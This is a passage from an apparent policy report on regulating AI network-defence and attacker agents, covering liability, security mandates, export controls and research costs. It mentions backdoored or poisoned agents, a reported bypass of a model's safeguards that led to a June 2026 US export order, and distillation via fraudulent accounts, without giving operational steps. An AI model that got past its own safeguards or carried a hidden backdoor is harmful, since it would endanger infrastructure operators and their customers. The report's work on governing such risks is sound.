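Suppose separate approval of every training change costs the electricity company £200,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a blackout caused by its agent from 3% to 1%. A blackout would cost the company £5 million and its customers £40 million. The safeguard is worth £100,000 a year to the company, which is less than it costs, so the company has a financial reason not to buy it. When customers' losses are included, the safeguard is worth £900,000 a year.

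The costs of real attacks have spread beyond the companies attacked. An attack on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the National Health Service, led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public an estimated £32.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. After an attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company and its suppliers. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise public borrowing by more than £30 billion, as reported in SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). These figures do not measure how much of the losses a legal standard would prevent.

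Liability law could provide some of the same incentive by making companies pay for the harm they cause. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) calls for clearer US rules on reasonable care and liability for cyber harm from frontier AI. Liability lets firms choose their own safeguards, but a small supplier may be unable to pay for the damage from a blackout. It would also be difficult to prove in court which supplier introduced a backdoor.

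### Evidence from earlier mandates

US defence contractors that handle sensitive information have had to meet a standard of 110 security requirements since the end of 2017. For years most reported their own scores, on a scale from −203 to 110. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors for the security company CyberSheath, 87% scored below 70. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so it benefits from reporting a large problem.

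These scores can be very misleading. In 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle claims over its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104, but an outside assessor later calculated −142. A contractor can therefore appear to meet a mandate for years unless someone independent checks its score.

Independent checks cost more, and the burden is heavier for small firms. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that certifying compliance with the 110 requirements, including yearly confirmations over three years, would cost a small firm about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. Spread over the three years, that is about 1.7% of revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million a year and about 0.002% for one that takes in $2 billion. The estimates exclude the cost of the security measures themselves, which contractors were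 already required to have.

Small firms may also start out less resilient. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the UK government's latest survey still found a resilience gap between large firms and small or medium-sized ones. ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* says the UK Bill would add another cost by letting regulators recover the full expense of their work. A regulator could charge a flat fee or one based on turnover, and only the second would be lower for small suppliers.

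The Pentagon's standard is also out of date. Its certification rule took effect in December 2024 but relied on a 2020 version of the requirements, which the US standards agency had replaced seven months earlier. More importantly for defence agents, the requirements are meant to keep information confidential, so a contractor could meet all 110 and still train an agent on poisoned data.

North American electricity companies have had mandatory cybersecurity standards for more than a decade. These already require companies to verify the source and integrity of software before installing it on their more important systems, where the supplier provides a way to do so. The standards have not prevented every violation, but inspections have uncovered some. In 2019 the industry's regulator announced a $10 million penalty against one company for 127 violations, 13 of which it considered serious.

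The evidence from Cyber Essentials is more encouraging. This UK certificate covers five basic controls, and the government has required it for some of its contracts since 2014. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, though some of that difference may reflect the kind of organisation that seeks certification rather than the controls themselves.

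Given these cases, a regulator could reasonably require a defence agent to have signed components, a log of training changes, separate approval and prompt reports of tampering, all of which an outsider can verify. It should be more cautious about requiring agents to pass a particular backdoor detector, because detectors are unreliable on new kinds of agent and suppliers could learn to satisfy the test without making the agent safer. The regulator could instead require suppliers to test their agents and disclose the method, error rates and failures, which would let the test change without a new law.

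### What the rules leave out

Laws based on training compute do not cover small agents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each example. Ten million steps with the CAGE2 winner's 20,938 parameters would take about 1.3 × 10¹² calculations, or perhaps ten times that if training reused each step. California's threshold is several trillion times higher than even the larger figure.

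Most small agents are research projects, and the EU AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. That exemption is reasonable while an agent defends only a simulated network, but the danger increases when someone connects it to a real one. Rules based on what an agent has permission to disconnect or erase would therefore fit the risk better than rules based on its size. Under such rules, an agent as small as the CAGE2 winner could run in a university laboratory without a certificate but would need one before it could isolate a control room.

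Regulators would need rules about an agent's authority as well as its supply chain. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) uses a thought experiment about a power-grid agent to examine international frameworks from the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. It concludes that the frameworks set out broad values but give little practical guidance on how far an agent may act alone or when it must hand a decision to a person. After a blackout, regulators may therefore find that no one approved the action that caused it. Yazdinejad and colleagues would place responsibility with the people who designed the agent and set its limits, and would require records good enough to reconstruct each decision.

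The law covers attacker agents even less. None of the security laws described here specifically requires a developer to isolate an attacker, register copies of it or delete it after training. A company that builds an attacker for its own use does not place a product on the EU market, and a small attacker falls far below the frontier-model thresholds. UK and EU rules on essential services may require the electricity company to secure the computers that hold the attacker, but a contractor that trains the same attacker elsewhere may have no such duty. Export controls could restrict who receives it abroad. Within the country, the electricity company would have to set its own terms in the contract, including where the contractor may store the attacker, who may use it and when the contractor must destroy every copy.

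## Export controls

Export controls, the third response that Lohn and colleagues suggested, govern who may receive a defence agent. They are the most restrictive of the responses because a government can forbid a sale even when the seller and the customer both have good security.

### How an export control works

Governments mainly control the export of weapons and "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations for dual-use items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. A licence permits a particular transaction and can carry conditions, such as a ban on passing the item to anyone else.

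Under the US rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. If a developer in Virginia shows the source code of a controlled attacker agent to an Indian colleague on a work visa, this counts as an export to India.

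Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A foreign colleague could therefore use the finished program without a licence. Model weights don't fit neatly into the category of object code or technology, but according to the essay, access to them is probably a release of technology.

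Published material generally falls outside the regulations, so a university that puts a simulator or a trained agent on a public website does not need a licence for foreigners to download it.

### The questions to ask, in order

Suppose an American developer wants to sell a defence agent to a power company in Japan. It should work through these questions:

1. Which agency's rules apply? If the developer designed the agent for a military customer, the State Department's separate arms regulations may cover it. Otherwise the developer looks to BIS.
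2. Is the item already public? CybORG, the open-source simulator, needs no licence. An unpublished agent that someone trained in CybORG does not share that exemption.
3. Does the transaction involve an export? Sending the files to Japan does, and so may showing source code to foreign staff at home. If the agent stays on an American server and the customer only sends it logs, the answer is in dispute.
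4. Which entry on the control list describes the item? Each entry has a code, such as 4D004 for certain intrusion tools. Items that fit no entry go into a residual category called EAR99, which seldom needs a licence.
5. Does that entry require a licence for Japan? The same item may need one for China and not for a close ally.
6. Who will use the agent, and for what? Even an EAR99 item needs a licence if the customer is on a government blacklist or will use it for certain military or intelligence purposes.
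7. Has BIS written to the developer? In an "is informed" letter, BIS can require a licence for a transaction that would not otherwise need one.
8. Does an exception apply? If a licence is necessary and no exception covers the sale, the developer has to apply and wait.

The developer should repeat the exercise for each new customer and whenever an update gives the agent new abilities. An agent initially classified as EAR99 could move into a controlled category if an update added an attack tool.

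### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The nearest precedent for controlling these agents comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use items. The members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and most EU countries, but not China. They set common control lists by consensus, which each country then has to write into its own law.

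In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on tools for "intrusion software". To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) notes that such software is implicitly related to vulnerabilities and exploits, which governments had not previously regulated.

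The controls cover products that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it. They do not cover the intrusion software itself, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains. A company that sells a program for controlling viruses may therefore be exporting a controlled item, but a traveller whose laptop carries a virus is not.

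On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed a rule to put the controls into US law. It received almost 300 comments, which raised substantial concerns about the rule's scope and its effect on legitimate security research and incident response (BIS, 2022). BIS abandoned the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

The members published three changes in December 2017:

- The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control", which describes malicious tools more specifically.
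- The entry for technology no longer covers information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- The entry for software no longer covers products that only provide ordinary updates.

Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the second change. Its writer had feared that the earlier wording would hinder researchers who report flaws or share the tools that control botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

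The US controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send these items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover heavily sanctioned countries or many users in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission.

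### How the text applies to defence and attacker agents

A defence agent probably falls outside the intrusion-software controls because, although it changes data when it restores a server, it is not designed to hide from the network's monitoring tools or defeat the network's protections. If it uses encryption, it may fall under a separate category, 5D002, which has its own exceptions.

How an attacker agent is classified depends on what its actions do. The table shows how the current rules most likely apply to unpublished items, though only BIS can officially classify an item for an American exporter.

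| Item | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defence agent that isolates and restores machines | Probably not | Its purpose is not to evade or defeat protection |
| Attacker agent that picks "exploit" from a menu in a simulator | Probably not | It produces and controls no working intrusion software |
| Attacker agent that operates real intrusion tools | Probably yes | It commands or delivers intrusion software |
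| General language model that can write exploits | Probably not | Its developer did not specially design it for intrusion |
| Instructions for building intrusion software | Yes, with exemptions | They are technology for its development |

Of Miles's two examples of attacker agents, described earlier, the one that took over machines in a simulated network would probably need no licence. The one connected to Cobalt Strike could send commands to software on a real machine, so its developer should assume that the controls apply. BIS (2022) has answered exporters' questions about penetration-testing software, which security firms use to attack their clients' networks with permission. One of the questions is about products that may fall under both 4D004 and the encryption category.

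The special-design requirement leaves a large gap. A general language model may be better at carrying out attacks than a purpose-built agent, yet it probably falls outside 4D004 because its developer built it for many purposes. An adapter trained to make the model carry out attacks is more likely to fall under the control.

The 2017 exemptions include cyber incident response, which the UK government (2025) defines in its control list as exchanging necessary information or software with those responsible for fixing a cybersecurity incident. The electricity company in the example could therefore send the trigger to the poisoned dataset's maintainers abroad, even if its warning contained controlled technology. It should take more care with a foreign customer that has no part in the repair.

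### Category 4E091

The Wassenaar text classifies software by purpose. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued under the Biden administration in January 2025, added a control based on the amount of computing used to train a model. It created category 4E091, which covered only the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The rule allowed some exports of weights to foreign data centres without a licence only if the data centres met strict security conditions. They had to store the weights on dedicated devices and vet everyone with access. They also had to measure how fast data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the data centre had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions, such as answering prompts.

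Six months is about 15.8 million seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, the condition would apply to any interface that could send more than

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 500{,}000\ \text{bits per second}$$

The same test for the CAGE2 winner's 84-kilobyte file gives about 0.04 bits per second, so almost any working connection would exceed it.

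The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, under President Trump, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), because the department had not completed the formal steps to remove it. Many commentators nonetheless described it as rescinded after the announcement. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

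### Why a computing threshold misses small agents

Category 4E091 misses small agents for the same reason as California's law, which has the same threshold. If the CAGE2 winner trained for 100 million steps, the rule of thumb given earlier would put the total at

$$C \approx 6 \times 20{,}938 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13}$$

The threshold of 10²⁶ is about 8 trillion times higher. At the speeds Lohn and colleagues measured, training this agent past the threshold would take roughly 100 billion years.

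A threshold as low as 10¹³ operations would cover the CAGE2 winner, but also a vast number of ordinary neural networks, including many that only sort photographs. The amount of computing is a poor indicator of whether a small agent can defend or attack a network.

A threshold works better for agents built on large language models, because an agent that contains a controlled base model contains controlled weights. The 2025 rule expressly covered foreign-made versions that had undergone further training. A developer could still avoid the category by starting from a published model.

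### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the US imposed its first export control on access to a particular AI model, by letter. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached US officials. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person "wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

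The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. American customers could in principle have kept their access. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the exemption covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

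#### The two sides' reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The fullest public account of the government's position comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Sacks also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

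Some reports said another reason was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer (2026) says in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account came from a single source and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the issue.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases of the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models tested could do the same.

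If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. Since the government has not published its own evidence, outsiders can't determine how dangerous the bypass was.

#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

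Neither provision clearly fit the order. The second concerns particular countries, yet the order applied to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. BIS had often sent "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* described the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

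The harder legal question was whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

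One argument for the government is that a user who sends enough prompts can train a copy of a model by distillation, so access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain. The essay in Harvard Law Review answers that skilled people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code as a deemed export. The other argument is that an individual answer, such as a working exploit, could itself be controlled technology. That might justify controlling dangerous answers, but the letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

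Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. A later analysis in the Harvard Law Review calls its legal backing novel and uncertain. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later.

#### The effect on defenders and foreign staff

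Mythos 5's users, organisations defending their networks, lost access to it for two weeks. US organisations that operate critical infrastructure were among the first to regain access on 26 June. Partners elsewhere waited longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations.

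Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the models they were helping to build. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw and would, over time, make foreign experts harder to recruit. The letter of 26 June restored the employees' access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, but did not mention Fable 5, the safer one, so they lacked permission to use Fable 5 for another four days.

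Fable 5's return also had a drawback for defenders. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. These commitments may improve security, but the government could have sought them without making both models unavailable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request that same month.

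Nobody has shown that an intruder succeeded because a defender lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which probably limited the harm. But a defence agent that sent its logs to Fable 5 would have stopped working on a Friday night, with little or no warning to its owner. National Law Review advised companies to find every internal tool and autonomous agent that called the two models, including those that switched to the newest model automatically.

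The electricity company is better protected because it keeps its own copy of its base model, which a vendor can't switch off remotely. It might still lose access to updates from an American vendor if it operates abroad. A fallback model from a second American vendor could fall under the same kind of order, so the electricity company should choose one with published weights or one from a supplier in another country, and test it in advance.

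### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed remote access again in November, with a new rule on chips. Chinese companies that can't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips can rent time on them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such arrangements from circumventing the existing limits on chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based there. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

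"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Because the licence requirement applies to the physical chips, BIS can restrict this kind of remote use without treating each session as an export, whereas the June order had no such physical item to rely on.

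The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to train a large base model, or to run a stolen one on rented chips. It will not stop anyone from training a small defence or attacker agent, because that doesn't require a data centre.

The same rule removed 4E091, so no entry on the US list now covers weights solely because of the computing used to train them. Weights can still need a licence because of who will receive them, or because they fit another entry. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with the June order.

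### Rules in the UK, the EU and China

The UK and the EU control the Wassenaar intrusion items, but neither list has a direct counterpart to 4E091. The European Union (2025) replaced its whole dual-use list after member states agreed to control additional items. EU governments can require a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if they have reason to believe a buyer will use it for repression or serious human rights abuses.

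UK and EU law differ most from US law on foreign staff, because neither has a general rule on deemed exports. A developer in London can usually show source code to an Indian colleague in the same office without a licence, but emailing the code to India counts as an export. There are exceptions, mainly for weapons of mass destruction.

In 2024 France and the UK launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort against the irresponsible spread and use of commercial hacking tools. Its code of practice for governments, adopted in April 2025, is voluntary. *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) is a guide to help supporting governments apply their existing export controls to such tools. Governments will probably treat attacker agents sold by companies in much the same way.

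China is not a member of Wassenaar and keeps its own control lists. Its 2020 Export Control Law covers transfers from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones, much as American rules cover transfers to foreign staff. Rules from 2021 forbid sharing details of an undisclosed software flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in a defence agent could therefore report it to the agent's developer, but not to the foreign electricity companies that use the agent.

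### Whether controls prevent theft

Export controls depend on people applying for licences, and someone who has already broken the law by stealing an agent won't apply for one to take it abroad.

Suppose *s* is the chance that a hostile group obtains an agent through a lawful sale, and *t* is the chance that it steals one. If the two are independent, its overall chance of obtaining the agent is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - t)$$

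If a company sells an attacker agent widely, *s* might be 30% and *t* 10%, making the overall chance 37%. Licensing that reduces *s* to 5% would lower the overall chance to 14.5%. The electricity company never intended to sell its defence agent, so *s* is already zero and licensing leaves the overall chance at 10%. Export controls are therefore most useful against the trade in attacker agents, and the Wassenaar text already covers attacker agents that operate real intrusion tools.

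Export controls can reduce theft indirectly. The 2025 rule would have made good security a condition of keeping controlled weights in some foreign data centres, but the government never enforced it. The rule also set no similar conditions for the American servers where developers train their models. A domestic law could require the same protection without export controls.

Deemed-export rules reduce the risk of theft by reducing the number of people with access to the agent. But they select people by nationality, so a citizen with a grievance or a large debt keeps their access while a trustworthy foreign colleague may lose it. Limiting access to those whose work requires it, as RAND recommends, would address the risk more directly. It would also cover contractors and cloud administrators who are citizens.

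A ban on foreign access would not reliably stop distillation either. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that users running distillation campaigns had already hidden their identities with thousands of fraudulent accounts. A licence requirement gives the government another offence to prosecute and companies a stronger reason to check who their customers are, but it doesn't make false identities easier to detect.

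Export controls hardly address tampering, because they restrict what leaves a country, not the poisoned datasets or backdoored base models that enter it. The electricity company can download either from abroad without anyone needing an export licence, because published files are exempt.

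## What the measures cost research and how to reduce the cost

Security rules can slow the research that makes defence agents better. Lohn and colleagues warned in 2023 that limits on sharing knowledge or data could stall a young field. Its teams were small, worked on few projects and could not count on continued funding. University projects could end because of delays that a large company would absorb.

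The 2023 report recommended that developers release simulators and trained agents, but in a passage about attacker agents it also called for tight controls on the spread of agent technology and know-how. The two recommendations are compatible if the controls cover only the items that would help an attacker most.

### What the field depends on

Researchers need simulators above all. Lohn and colleagues partly credit the growth of reinforcement learning to an open framework from OpenAI that made simple training environments easy to create. Hicks and colleagues argue that representing network defence in a form that an agent can learn from is a bigger obstacle to better defence agents than the learning algorithms are. A rule that kept simulators secret would therefore restrict the work that most needs to improve.

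Research into the security of these agents also relies on open simulators. The CAGE-2 backdoor experiment and BAE Systems' tests with trained attackers, both described earlier, used a simulator that other researchers can obtain. If it had been secret, they could not have tried to repeat the results.

Competitions attract people to a field and give them a common test. Lohn and colleagues point to the driverless-vehicle races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished in 2004, but five did in 2005. DARPA later ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built "cyber reasoning systems" that find and repair software flaws automatically. These systems became available as open-source software afterwards. They do not respond to intruders, but a defence agent could use one to fix the flaw that let an intruder in.

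Incident data is harder to obtain than software. Designers need it to make simulated networks and attacks realistic, and an agent can learn faster if it first imitates the recorded actions of human defenders. Skilled people are also scarce. Lohn and colleagues found that demand for AI skills and for cybersecurity skills exceeded the global supply, and that even fewer people had both. A rule that excludes foreign researchers further reduces the number available.

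### Security research under the Wassenaar controls

The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software show how export rules can affect security research. In 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Japan. As sponsor, HP bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the companies that could fix them. Threatpost reported that HP saw no clear way to get export licences that quickly. HP's legal costs were reported to be $1 million, a figure that the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, stood by but HP would not confirm.

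HP still planned to take part in the Canadian contest the following spring, and both Ruiu and HP found Canada's version of the rules clearer. Some of the burden on research therefore came from how Japan implemented the controls. The case is relevant to competitions in which teams from several countries exchange attacker agents that operate real intrusion tools, but it has little relevance to CAGE, where an attacker picks actions from a menu in a simulation.

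Grant Willcox, a British student, removed working exploits from his dissertation on ways around a Microsoft security tool. Threatpost called his work one of the few publicly reported cases of research harmed by export controls. But *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (The Register, 2015) reports that Willcox also blamed his university's ethics board, so the exploits might have been removed even without the controls.

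Most of the larger numbers are forecasts about a rule that the US government proposed in 2015 and then abandoned. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. They thought the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations. BSA (2015), a software trade association, also predicted thousands of licences for its members. Both were trying to change the rule, and their forecasts can't be checked because it never took effect. But Google did identify a real problem. It asked for an exemption for people who report a flaw to get it fixed, and the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure in 2017.

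Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, described a problem closer to that of a defence agent. He had studied the security of "smart grid" devices, which he could obtain only by signing a confidentiality agreement. The exemption for published material did not cover confidential results, and many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so he feared that discussing the results within his own team could require a licence.

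A university that helped the electricity company test its agent would work under similar conditions, with secret network data and possibly foreign students. The risk is much lower than Bratus feared, because a defence agent probably falls outside the controls and the US exception introduced in 2022 covers most destinations. The risk would still matter if the team connected an attacker agent to real tools.

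### Studies of researchers' output

Two large studies measure what happened to American scientists with Chinese collaborators as tensions between the countries grew. Neither isolates the effect of export licensing, but both have comparison groups, which the Wassenaar cases lack.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined investigations that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2018, mostly into scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. The study compared 35,140 life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

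Average yearly citations fell from 383.8 to 147.4 in the group with Chinese collaborators and from 114.0 to 47.9 in the comparison group. Both fell sharply because newer papers had had less time to attract citations. The first group kept 38.4% of its earlier level and the second kept 42.0%, so the relative loss was

$$1 - \frac{147.4 / 383.8}{47.9 / 114.0} \approx 9\%$$

After adjusting for differences between the scientists, Jia and colleagues estimated that citations fell by 10.5%. The number of papers in PubMed, a database of medical and life-science research, fell by only 2.1%. The gap began to appear in 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain all of it.

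*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also covers engineering and computing. It compares 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 matched scientists who had worked only with people in other countries. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

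Many scientists changed topic, and those who did generally lost less funding. In the most sensitive fields, however, changing topic was associated with larger losses. Li and colleagues also found that the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) similarly reports that fear of investigation led some Chinese-American scientists to consider avoiding federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science.

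Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field she could analyse. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields with more military uses, such as computer science and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. This is some evidence that the decline is not simply a withdrawal from sensitive research. Wagner attributes much of the overall fall to rapid growth in purely Chinese research, which lowers the foreign share even if the number of joint papers stays the same.

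Her conference draft has no method for separating the effect of policy from other causes, and it can't count collaborations that never began. It also contains errors, such as describing growth from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million as 54%, when it is about 117%. The draft reports that in a sample of computer science papers with Chinese authors, the word "malware" became 83% less frequent between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, compared with 11% worldwide. Wagner thinks researchers may have described the same work in safer terms, but they may also have changed topic or stopped publishing the work.

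How far these results apply to defence agents depends on why output fell. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who described a loss of NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start joint projects. Restrictions on foreign staff could similarly reduce the number of students and collaborators and discourage joint projects, without causing a loss of funding. A 10% loss is therefore probably too high an estimate for a licence rule that covers a few attacker agents. It could be too low for a ban on all foreign staff, such as the one in the June 2026 directive.

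### The cost of secure computing

High-security computing takes time as well as money. Suppose a university team of five moves its work into an isolated room, and each person spends two hours of a 40-hour week carrying files in and out, waiting for approval and filling in logs. The team loses 5% of its working time. If each researcher costs £80,000 a year, the lost time is worth £20,000 a year, on top of the cost of any equipment.

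Stricter measures take more staff time. The draft SL5 standard requires people to work in pairs in the most secure areas. If a team does a tenth of its work there and the second person only watches, the team needs 10% more staff time. These figures are illustrative. A team considering such a change could measure the effect by recording its hours for a month before and after a trial.

A small agent is cheap to isolate, but an agent built on a language model may need a large cluster. Lohn and colleagues note that people who can set up and maintain large computing systems are hard to find. They suggest giving researchers shared facilities, perhaps at a subsidised price. A shared facility would spread the cost of security, but having many teams' agents in one place would make it a more valuable target.

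### What weak security costs

Researchers also lose time when security fails. If an attacker poisons a simulator that 20 teams use, and each team must repeat two months of experiments, they lose 40 months of work in total. Checking a signature and a hash for each release takes minutes. Theft can also make research less open, because a company whose incident data is stolen from a university will be reluctant to share more.

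Open release can help attackers directly. Lohn and colleagues note that tools for finding software flaws are useful to both sides, and they recommend research into which technologies would improve defence more than attack. Whether a tool favours defence depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws it finds. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months, and that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing them. Until those flaws are fixed, a public tool that found them would give attackers a list of targets.

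However, withholding a tool may only delay access to similar ones. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The delay justifies the burden on research only if defenders use the time to make repairs.

### Publishing the simulator but not the attacker

A developer can publish a simulator with synthetic networks and scripted attackers, and keep trained attacker agents private. Other researchers could then train defenders, compare scores and look for errors in the simulator. The electricity company could publish such a simulator without revealing its real network.

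Withholding the attacking agent protects little if the agent is small, because anyone with the simulator can soon train a replacement. It is more useful when the agent took a great deal of computing to train or can operate real intrusion tools. The developer should also withhold the code that connects a simulated action to a working exploit, since a thief could otherwise use that code with any attacking agent.

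Keeping attacker agents private hinders outside researchers, because defenders trained only against scripted attacks may fail against other kinds. These researchers therefore need some way to test their agents against the private attackers.

### Testing on a closed range

One option is a closed range, based on the controlled facilities that Lohn and colleagues suggested. Outsiders could test an agent there without seeing the network, its data or the attackers:

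1. Researchers develop and debug their agent on a public simulator.
2. They send the finished agent to the range, where staff run it on isolated machines in case it contains hostile code.
3. The range tests it many times against private attackers.
4. Staff return a score and delete everything the agent recorded.

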